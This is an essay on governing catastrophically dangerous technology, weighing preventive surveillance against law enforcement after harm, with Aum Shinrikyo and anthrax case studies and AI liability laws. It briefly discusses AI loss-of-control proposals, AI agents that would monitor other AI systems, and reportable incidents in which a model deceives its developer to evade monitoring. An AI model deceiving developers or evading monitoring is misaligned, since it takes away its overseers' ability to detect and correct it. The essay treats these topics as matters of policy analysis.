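# Global surveillance before harm or law enforcement after it: two ways to control dangerous technology

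## The two approaches and the choice between them

Some technologies could let a few people or states do harm on the scale of a civilization. Societies can control these technologies in two broad ways. Preventive surveillance monitors people to find and stop harmful acts before anyone carries them out. Its most ambitious form would cover everyone on Earth, under an authority able to impose rules on every state. After-harm enforcement, also called reactive law enforcement, leaves people free until harm has occurred. The authorities then investigate, punish the offender, compensate victims, repair what they can and possibly learn from what happened. Existing legal systems use both approaches, so the practical dispute is mostly about how far to move from one towards the other, and for which technologies.

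The threshold for how bad the harm must be is a matter of convention. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets it at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In this debate, a dangerous technology is one that lets a small number of actors cause harm on roughly that scale. A biological example would be a virus engineered so that a single malicious release starts a pandemic and kills billions. Nuclear weapons are the example that already exists. Nine states have them, and the arsenals held some 70,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War. In AI, the example might be a military system that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state attacks first. The nuclear case has eighty years of history, whereas arguments about the other two rely heavily on analogy and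 forecast.

### When the law can step in

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, offers a useful way to sort the options. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, by who intervenes and by when they intervene. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) distinguished three times to intervene: before an act, after an act whether or not it does harm, and after harm.

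A town that fences its reservoir to keep polluters out intervenes before anyone acts, and it doesn't need to identify or threaten a polluter. A speeding fine comes after the act, and the driver pays even if nobody was hurt. A hotel owner may likewise be fined for missing sprinklers even if the building never catches fire. Lawyers and economists call such penalties act-based sanctions. A damages suit comes only after harm, so a cyclist can sue a driver for an injury but not for a near miss.

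Preventive surveillance operates before a harmful act, and law enforcement operates after the harm is done. Calling enforcement "reactive" can mislead, because fines and lawsuits also aim to prevent harm through deterrence, by making the expected penalty of an act outweigh its expected gain to the person considering it. Unlike a physical barrier such as a fence, a fine does not work on a polluter who does not care about penalties.

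Shavell's classification of the main areas of law shows how much ordinary practice mixes the moments:

| Area of law | When it steps in | Who starts the process | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tort (civil claims for injury) | After harm | The injured party | A suit for damages after a crash |
| Contract | After harm | The injured party | A claim for losses from a broken agreement |
| Safety regulation | Before and after acts | The state | A restaurant that may not open until it passes inspection; a ticket for ignoring a stop sign |
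| Injunction (a court order to stop) | Before and after acts | A private party | An order to give up ferocious dogs |
| Criminal law | Before acts, after acts and after harm | The state | An officer who takes away a gun; a sentence for attempted murder; a heavier one for murder |

Driving alone involves the whole range of controls. The state tests people before it lets them drive, fines them for speeding, and makes them pay for the damage they cause. Shavell notes that it could also seat a police officer next to every driver to stop each bad turn before it happens, but he dismisses the idea as absurdly expensive. That officer would do for driving roughly what universal preventive surveillance would do for all activities. Cheap cameras and software that interprets their footage have made such close monitoring much less absurd than it was in 2003.

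"Before the act" always means before some particular act, a complication that matters more for dangerous technology than for traffic. In Shavell's basic model, a person chooses whether to commit a single act, such as firing a gun. In practice the person may brandish the gun first, and an officer who makes an arrest at that point is penalizing the brandishing and preventing the shooting. Almost any project to build a weapon requires several such earlier steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, ordering equipment and running experiments. A law against holding a pathogen without a licence is an act-based sanction on the holding and a preventive measure against the attack that might follow. Anyone who wants to stop an attack in advance therefore needs an earlier step that is both visible and suspicious. On Shavell's account, the best moment to intervene depends on what the state knows, how well penalties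 work and what each method costs.

### Timing, reach and jurisdiction

The contrast between global surveillance and reactive policing combines three questions that can be answered separately: when to intervene, how many people to watch, and whether the authority must be global.

A government can make any one of these choices without making the other two. The reservoir fence is preventive, but it requires no surveillance, and the town that builds it needs no agreement from other countries. A city can film every car on its roads and view the recordings only after a crash, which combines mass surveillance with enforcement after harm. Rules can also be global while remaining reactive and fairly unobtrusive. International agreements on copyright and patents oblige states to act against domestic firms that infringe them, and threaten sanctions against states that do not, but they do not require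 anyone to monitor the whole population.

Answering each question yes or no gives eight combinations. The usual contrast, between watching everyone everywhere in advance and leaving national police to solve crimes afterwards, covers two of them. Much of what governments do about dangerous materials falls among the other six. For example, a single country might license the few laboratories allowed to hold anthrax.

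Bostrom distinguishes a gap within states, which cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, from a gap between states, which cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate. Damage from greenhouse gases builds up slowly, so governments can hold polluters to account after the fact and tolerate a few violators; the difficulty is getting enough governments to agree. With a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, the states are the threat, and close surveillance of their citizens does little to restrain them. Bostrom thinks it could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with strong control over their populations. An easily made plague involves both gaps, because individuals could release it and a single country that declined to police them would endanger the rest.

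### From atomic energy to AI

Proposals for a world authority over a dangerous technology go back to 1946, when two American plans, the Acheson-Lilienthal report and then the Baruch Plan, called for international control of atomic energy. The United Nations never adopted the Baruch Plan.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended the opposite view just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky 1979) describes the choice as one between anticipation and resilience, and defines resilience as the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. Wildavsky argued that the evils that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened. In his view, a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need to cope with a surprise. It also drives out small organizations that cannot afford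 the precautions, so its response to unforeseen problems is uniform, late and probably mistaken. But he wrote that leaving every danger to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and that the real question was how to balance the two. His later book, *Searching for Safety*, likewise allows that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but holds that learning from error is usually better. The argument is strong for reactors and steam engines, but it assumes that some people will survive the harm and be able to learn from it.

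That assumption troubled Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules). He worried that their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also worried about access. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large-scale programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need little beyond knowledge, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

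Joy rejected the alternatives. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Defensive shields, such as a proposed immune system of tiny machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, could attack the living things they were meant to protect. The only option Joy saw left was "relinquishment", which meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which preceded the 1972 international treaty against them.

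Joy saw that giving up research would also require surveillance, because somebody would have to check that laboratories and companies had stopped. Atomic tests had been fairly easy to detect, but commercial and military work in these fields look much alike. He therefore expected verification "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in physical facilities, and strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and to report colleagues who broke it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, disagreed within the year. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

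The attacks of 2001 prompted a hard look at what reactive policing had achieved. In February 1993 a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York had killed six people. The FBI identified the rental van within days and arrested the man who had rented it. The detective work was superb, but Ramzi Yousef, who planted the bomb, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000 people. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, traces how the convictions hid the larger danger. Trials are meant to prove the guilt of the defendants, and once these had done so, the public considered the matter closed. Enforcement after the harm had punished the bombers but taught the country very little about the wider threat, and Usama Bin Ladin's network stayed out of view.

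The bureau's habits reinforced this. According to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Law Enforcement, Counterterrorism, and Intelligence Collection in the United States*, the FBI rewarded agents for arrests and prosecutions, and on September 11, 2001 only about 1,300 agents, six per cent of its personnel, worked on counterterrorism. There were also legitimate reasons for caution. The FBI had spied on Martin Luther King and other political figures in earlier decades, and restrictions on domestic intelligence followed when this became public. Prevention did not always require mass surveillance. In June 1993, a single informant enabled the FBI to break up a plan to bomb New York's tunnels and other landmarks.

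Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001 and sickened 17 others. The US Justice Department closed its investigation only in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher, had acted alone. Ivins had already died, so the case never went to trial.

Congress responded to the attacks by requiring laboratories to register their holdings of certain pathogens. A committee of scientists and security experts wanted oversight to begin earlier, when research is planned. Its report for the National Academies, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven classes of experiment that reviewers should examine before anyone performs them, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread more easily. Local biosafety committees would review proposals first and refer hard cases to a national body, while journals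 would regulate publication themselves. This was early intervention aimed at a small professional group within one country, and the report acknowledged that American rules would give little protection unless other countries adopted them too.

James Hughes, a public policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, took up the international side in a direct reply to Joy, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He accepted that the dangers were real but called relinquishment unworkable. States had never managed to prohibit a whole technology that also had valuable civilian uses, and the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons. Hughes also argued that a ban would stop the research that produces vaccines and other defences. Humanity, he added, may need the technologies Joy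 wanted to give up to protect itself from natural plagues and asteroids.

Hughes proposed "global and prophylactic" regulation, run by international agencies with powers of surveillance and backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. For example, he cited the biologist George Church's proposal that every machine for making DNA should carry an electronic locator, block attempts to make dangerous pathogens and be supplied only to approved laboratories. Hughes conceded that inspectors can be fooled, that small laboratories are hard to find, and that the idea of a "facility" to inspect hardly applies to AI.

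Joy and Hughes disagreed less than it seems. Both wanted action before harm and accepted intrusive, worldwide verification, but they differed over whether to stop the research or supervise it. Hughes's main objection to Joy's approach, that states will not go along with it, applies almost equally to his own plan. His survey of arms control mostly describes governments refusing inspections. He answers that there is no other choice, but this shows at most that an inspection regime is needed, not that governments would accept one.

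Bostrom's 2019 paper gave the debate its present vocabulary. He argued that some future invention might make devastation almost certain unless states could cooperate reliably and stop nearly every attempt in advance. He left open whether any such invention exists. He also said he had set aside most objections to surveillance and world governance, which readers who treat the paper as a policy proposal tend to forget.

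Since then, part of the discussion has moved from people who misuse technology to AI systems that might do harm themselves. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that society will eventually live in a "state of vulnerability" to advanced AI, in which nobody can establish beforehand that humans will keep control of a given system. It bases this conclusion on a theoretical mapping of possible futures, which it describes as speculation, and recommends layers of safeguards that would have to hold for as long as the system runs. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that legal liability for what autonomous systems do is essential but will not be enough. One possible supplement, which the paper itself calls provocative, is AI "policing agents" that would monitor other AI systems in real time and intervene when their behaviour crossed a set threshold. The paper warns that such agents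 could become a new form of surveillance, open to abuse. Monitoring everything an AI system does would also reveal a good deal about the people who use it for their work and private affairs, although watching machines does seem less objectionable than watching people.

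## How control after harm works

Control after harm works in steps, and a failure at an early step weakens all the later ones. Somebody has to notice the harm and realize that a person caused it. Investigators then have to identify the culprit, and a court has to impose a penalty, which should deter others from doing the same. Meanwhile, doctors, insurers and engineers repair what they can, and legislators revise the rules to make a recurrence less likely.

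Even recognizing an attack can take a long time. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh caused a salmonella outbreak in Oregon. According to Benjamin Wittes's *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010), a Brookings Institution paper on biological weapons and the US Constitution, investigators needed a year to realize that the outbreak was an attack. Nobody was looking for a culprit during that year.

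The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose people recognize half of all offences of some kind, and the authorities punish the culprit in half of those cases. An offender then has only a 25 per cent chance of being punished.

### The size of the penalty

Jeremy Bentham gave the basic rule for setting a fine in 1789, and Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (2008) restate it in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economic theory that has grown up since. If the chance of catching an offender is fixed, the best fine equals the harm divided by that chance:

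fine = harm ÷ probability of detection

If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000. An offender then expects to pay $1,000 on average, which equals the harm. This deters someone who would gain $800 from the act but not someone who would gain $1,200, which is acceptable under the theory because the gain exceeds the harm. If each fine also costs the state $200 to impose, the fine should rise by $200.

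In this simple version, deterrence depends only on the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. A $10,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of detection therefore deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a one-in-four chance, and the state needs fewer inspectors to enforce the higher fine. The economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article revived the subject, concluded that fines should be as high as possible and detection correspondingly rare.

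Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to keep penalties below the maximum. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has no legal reason to spare the victim, so penalties should increase with the harm. Courts also make mistakes, and a wrongful conviction weakens deterrence just as a wrongful acquittal does, because people who may be fined even if they obey the law have less to lose by offending. If courts wrongly convict 10 per cent of innocent defendants and wrongly acquit 10 per cent of guilty ones, and innocent people are as likely to come before them as offenders, then offending raises the expected fine in the example by $800 instead of $1,000.

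For a catastrophe, the formula gives fines that nobody could collect. If the harm is $1 trillion and the chance of detection is one in four, the fine would be $4 trillion. Prison terms are limited too, because an offender can serve at most one lifetime.

### Culprits who cannot pay

An example from Shavell shows how quickly this problem appears, even at small scale. An act is worth 50 to the person considering it and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so society would prefer that the person refrain. One way to discourage the act is to make the person pay for the harm if it occurs. Another is to charge a certain penalty of 100 for the act itself, whether or not anything goes wrong. In both cases the person can lose no more than he owns:

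| What the person owns | Expected loss if he pays only for harm | Loss if he pays for the act | Which penalty deters him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 30 | Neither |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | The penalty for the act |
| 300 | 30 | 100 | The penalty for the act |
| 500 | 50 | 100 | Both |

If an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000, a penalty for harm can deter him only if he has at least 500 to lose, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 cancels the benefit. A certain penalty for the act itself can deter him if he has only 50. The gap widens as harm becomes less likely. If the act had a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 10,000, the expected harm would be the same, but he would need at least 5,000 for a penalty for harm to deter him.

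The alternative's weak point is its assumption that the penalty is certain. Someone has to detect the act before it can be penalized, and the act may leave no victim and no damage. If inspectors catch only half of those who commit it, the person needs assets of 100 rather than 50. That is still far below 500, but the advantage shrinks as the chance of detection falls.

The threat of a lawsuit can also deter companies too little. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) supposes that a firm chooses how much to spend on care, knowing that it might escape a lawsuit and that it cannot pay out more than it owns. The best choice for society would reflect the full harm, but the firm considers only the chance of a suit multiplied by the harm or its own assets, whichever is smaller. If a firm with $10 billion sells a product that might do $100 billion of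 damage, and victims have an even chance of tracing the damage to its source, the firm will take only the care appropriate to a $5 billion accident.

### When to step in

Much law applies only after harm has occurred, even though penalties for acts deter more people than penalties for harm, and a fence stops even people whom no penalty would deter. Shavell's reasons for this concern knowledge, the force of penalties and cost.

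The state needs to know much less if it waits for harm before acting. Officials may not know how likely somebody is to step on an exposed live wire, so they cannot set a sensible fine for leaving it there. Once someone is injured, the injury is evidence of the danger. A state should therefore lean towards acting late when it knows less than the people creating a risk, and act early when it knows more. If a regulator knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmers who spray it do not, the threat of a lawsuit will not change what they do, but a ban will. Telling the farmers about the danger might work equally well where that is cheap.

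This comparison assumes that either developers or regulators know how dangerous the technology is. When a technology is new, both may be guessing, and the main argument for waiting is then that they will learn from small accidents before a large one occurs.

Penalties for causing harm deter people when the state can find offenders and the offenders have something to lose. Where either condition fails, there is a stronger case for prevention or for penalizing the dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. Shavell uses this to explain why states regulate nuclear plants and theatres in advance. A fire or a radiation leak could do far more damage than the owner could pay for, and decades later nobody may be able to tell which cancers the leak caused. The same reasoning explains why criminal law punishes attempts. The law tends not to punish people whom the police find at a very early stage,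 when the expected harm is still small or hard to judge.

It is often cheaper to act only after harm occurs, because dangerous behaviour usually harms nobody. Shavell guesses that a system for judging all such behaviour would handle at least a thousand times as many cases as the courts now hear for accidents. Regulators keep costs down by checking things that are easy to see. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a hotel has sprinklers but cannot watch for oily rags in the storeroom all year. Prevention is sometimes cheaper, as when a toll gate keeps lorries with hazardous cargo out of a tunnel.

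Since each method leaves gaps, states usually combine them. Regulators do not know how dangerous each firm is, so they set one standard for all, which is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. In Shavell's model, adding liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed the standard, and the regulator can then relax it a little for everyone else. But if firms are too poor to pay damages, or too unlikely to be sued, none does more than the standard requires and liability adds nothing. The model therefore gives little support for using lawsuits to control the largest harms, at least when the suits come only after the harm.

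### Certainty and severity

Evidence on crime goes against Becker's advice to make penalties rare and heavy. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes in *Deterrence* (2017), a chapter reviewing the evidence, that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He had reached much the same view in a longer review in 2013, which the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarizes for policymakers.

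He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomized trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail got people to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law threatened repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, and people one conviction away from that sentence had about 20 per cent fewer arrests than similar people further from it. The long sentences probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and became subject to the adult courts.

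The fifth study surveyed young men and found that when they reached adulthood, they raised their estimate of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car by about five percentage points. They did not report committing fewer crimes, which counts against the simple claim that certainty deters. In line with Nagin's emphasis on apprehension, a higher chance of arrest may matter more than a higher chance of jail after it, because a person can lose a job or the respect of family and friends through arrest alone, whatever the court does later.

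Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the components similarly, with the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. The book that Cambridge University Press introduces in *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) objects to most of this research, arguing that certainty, severity and speed interact. The objection fits the formula for fines, which multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection, so the result is zero if either is zero. Nagin similarly argues that certainty worked in the case of the unpaid fines because something unpleasant was certain to follow.

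Nearly all this evidence concerns common offences, and attacks with weapons of mass destruction are far too rare to study this way. The evidence may apply better to companies, which repeatedly decide whether to report an accident or pay for a safety test. It also makes the contrast between enforcement and surveillance less clear, because the best-supported way to strengthen deterrence is to catch more offenders, and cameras, location records and DNA databases are among the obvious ways to do that.

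### Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–1995

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect led by Shoko Asahara. On 27 June 1994, members vaporized the nerve agent sarin with a heater in a car park in the city of Matsumoto and used a fan to blow it towards nearby homes. They were trying to stop three judges from ruling against the sect in a land dispute. Eight people died and about 140 were injured, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice. On 20 March 1995, members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, while more recent accounts give 14 dead.

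In the nearly nine months between the attacks, the police worked out who was probably responsible. They started badly, by suspecting a local man who kept chemicals at home. In July a strong smell spread from the sect's compound in Yamanashi prefecture and reportedly killed plants nearby. Police went to the compound, but the sect refused to let them in and they did not pursue the matter, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). By early August investigators had noticed that one of the Matsumoto victims was a judge in a case involving Aum, and they knew that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. On 16 November the national police laboratory found sarin residue in soil from near the compound. This chronology comes from Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at the National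 Police Agency and published a book about it in 2025. Nippon.com reviewed it under the book's own title, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*

Four more months went by. Senior officers feared for the lives of anyone they sent into a sarin plant, and they needed protective clothing from the military. The agency wanted Tokyo's elite investigators, but only three prefectural forces had jurisdiction, and Tokyo's police had no Aum case. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the police had planned a raid for December and that the Kobe earthquake in January delayed it again. In the meantime, Aum members killed one man with the nerve agent VX and poisoned two others. Then they abducted a notary's official in Tokyo, who died in captivity. The abduction gave Tokyo's police a case, and the police set the raid for 22 March.

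Japanese investigators later concluded that Aum's leaders had learned of the planned police raid and attacked the subway to disrupt it. Polinsky and Shavell's kidnapper example helps to explain why the threat of punishment did not deter them. The leaders had already committed several murders, including those of a lawyer, his wife and their infant son in 1989. Japan has the death penalty, so they already faced the heaviest punishment available before they attacked the subway.

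The police could have intervened earlier under existing law. The ministry's list of Asahara's convictions includes building the sarin plant between November 1993 and December 1994, before Japan passed its special laws on sarin. In Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'*, Kakimi says that the police could have searched the compound before finishing their inquiries, because they already suspected that it held sarin. They could also have pushed harder on the lawyer's disappearance, about which a follower had given them a tip. After the subway attack, the police used ordinary law to arrest people for offences as minor as trespassing, riding stolen bicycles and failing to return a library book (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Powers that broad would have been enough to intervene in 1994, though police could use the same pretexts against any unpopular group.

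Even the half-hearted police visit of July 1994 may have saved lives. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports speculation that Aum dismantled the spraying vehicle it had used in Matsumoto because the police had alarmed it, and so had to rely on plastic bags in Tokyo. Experts told the Senate staff that the Tokyo attack could have killed tens of thousands if Aum had used better sarin and a better way of spreading it.

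Japan revised its rules quickly by comparison. It enacted a law against chemical weapons on 5 April 1995, 16 days after the attack, and brought its controls on sarin into force a month later, according to *Chemical Weapons* by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Parliament also passed the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995). These laws made it easier to act against any future sarin plant, although in dealing with the first one the police had lacked decisiveness and coordination more than legal authority.

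### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the American anthrax case, identifying the sender was the slow step. The first letters were postmarked 18 September 2001. On 4 October, officials announced the first known case, a Florida photo editor. The sender posted a second batch, addressed to two senators, between 6 and 9 October. By then officials knew of the first case, but nobody knew whom to stop. The attacks killed five people between 5 October and 21 November.

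The investigation took seven years. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes more than 600,000 hours of work, over 10,000 interviews on six continents and more than 1,000 possible suspects. Scientists had to develop genetic tests for the case before they could trace the powder to its source. In 2002 the public learned that investigators were interested in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Investigators cleared him only when the new tests pointed to one flask, stored in rooms he had never had permission to enter.

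Bruce Ivins, the researcher whom the department blamed, had created and maintained that flask. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. A National Research Council committee was more cautious than the department about the laboratory work, finding that the scientific evidence could not by itself show where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The government's case also included Ivins's late hours in the laboratory before each mailing and the origin of the envelopes.

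If Ivins was the sender, the authorities could have intervened earlier simply by keeping him away from anthrax. A panel of experts reporting to a federal judge, quoted by Lawfare, found that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. The information was in his medical records for anyone who pursued it, as Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* reported. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and withdrew his access to the strain only in November 2007, according to CBS News. Such warning signs are much easier to recognize when one already knows whom to check. Still, a closer check on the few people with access to that flask would have intruded on far fewer lives than the investigation did.

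Wittes describes a warning that somebody did act on. Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria from a private company on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The company sent them, but an employee then had doubts and contacted the Centers for Disease Control. The authorities obtained a warrant and found pathogens and explosives in Harris's home and car. It had been a crime in the United States since 1989 for individuals to possess biological agents for use as weapons, and Congress widened that offence after the anthrax letters of 2001. Wittes thinks that nobody could now build a biological arsenal without breaking several laws, but that these laws would only inconvenience a determined attacker.

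His reason is that investigation depends on a short list of suspects. Few people can obtain enriched uranium, but the equipment and training for genetic engineering are spread across universities and companies in many countries. After an attack, the authorities may not know whether a state, a group or one person was responsible, or even that there was an attack. An infection can travel for days before anyone has symptoms. The anthrax case took seven years, even though it was comparatively easy because the disease did not spread from person to person and the strain narrowed the search to a small number of laboratories.

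### Limiting the damage

Between the first sign of harm and the punishment of whoever caused it, someone has to keep the harm from growing. After the anthrax letters of 2001, officials could do this without knowing who had sent them. About 10,000 people who might have inhaled spores took antibiotics, and officials closed and decontaminated buildings. The decontamination was slow. Washington's main contaminated mail centre reopened after 26 months, and the one in New Jersey after almost three and a half years.

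A large part of the case for resilience over control is that resilience protects people whatever the source of the harm. A vaccine protects against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack. A hospital can treat victims even if nobody has identified a suspect, and a country that builds one benefits even if its neighbours do nothing. Wittes argues that in biology the best defence is good public health and more of the research that also makes attacks possible, so restricting that research would hold back people developing cures more than people planning harm. He therefore expects responsibility for security to spread to thousands of companies and universities.

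Resilience also changes which acts need controlling. In Shavell's example, the act was worth 50 and had a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000 in harm. If better medicine cut that harm to 300, the expected harm would fall to 30, and society would no longer want to forbid the act. More culprits could also pay for the smaller harm. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has less to gain from attacking a population that can treat itself.

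Control after harm works in software, though it is under strain. Programs contain flaws that attackers can use to break in, and the usual response is to publish the flaw, issue a correction (a patch) and keep backups in case the patch comes too late. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, a November article on the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the figures, attributes most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. Since more than 98 per cent of flaws did no known harm, treating every one as an emergency would waste a great deal of effort. But because the share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled,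 to about 1,400.

Resilience works unusually well for computers. An administrator can restore a wiped server from yesterday's copy, and a company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight. Vaccines take longer to make and deliver, and deaths in the meantime are irreversible. An attacker can also prepare for the defence. Wittes imagines a student who alters smallpox so that it infects people despite vaccination, which would defeat the vaccine stockpile that made waiting seem safe. Resilience is thus a strong policy where harm spreads slowly enough for a response to catch up. For the fastest harms, someone has to pay for and put in place protections before anything has happened, such as filtered air in buildings or vaccines that work against whole families of viruses.

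### Liability and incident reports for AI developers

An AI developer whose system caused a catastrophe would be like the firm with $10 billion that causes a $100 billion accident. Ordinary damages would give it too little reason to be careful, and after the worst accidents there might be no court in which to sue. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no damages award for it could be enforced in practice. It proposes that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that risked a much larger one, so that developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens.

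Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $100 million, which the developer could pay for, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million, but the developer will never pay for the catastrophe afterwards. To make the developer take account of that risk, a court would have to add $1 billion to the award for the smaller accident, since a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. This is the same formula as for the optimal fine, with the chance of the smaller accident in place of the chance of detection.

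The proposal deals with culprits who cannot pay, but it does not help if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. It also gives up much of the appeal of liability, which is that courts are good at measuring harm that has already happened. A judge or jury would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in a billion, and the award would vary a thousandfold with the answer. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil would therefore need judges or legislators to change the law. He also favours compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness.

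State legislators have so far put more effort into getting accidents reported. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Reportable incidents include some that injure nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), in the trade publication The Paypers, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster,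 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

None of the three laws requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model. They mostly strengthen the first and last steps of the chain, by bringing incidents to light and giving regulators information to learn from. Their fines for failing to report incidents are act-based sanctions. New York's fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a developer under the law. A company that put its chance of discovery at one in four would expect to lose $250,000 by hiding an incident, and the bad publicity from reporting it could easily cost more. If Nagin's findings apply to companies, Illinois's auditors and California's protected whistleblowers will matter more than the size of the fine,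 because they make incidents harder to hide.

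## Why waiting for harm might fail

Control after harm works only if enough people survive to respond and would-be offenders care about punishment. Bostrom's case for acting earlier starts from the possibility that one or both conditions will not hold for a future technology.

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

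### Easy nuclear weapons

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, where nuclear bombs can be made from materials such as batteries and glass, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have wondered why and worked out the danger. Scientists abroad would have discovered it independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated batteries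 and glass, raided homes and executed people for possessing the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and the bombing ends only when nobody can build a bomb. Even if detectives solved every bombing, cities could still be destroyed.

The danger depends on how destructive a weapon is as well as how easy it is to make. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year of work to make one. If the weapon is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, only one team has to succeed, and Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years.

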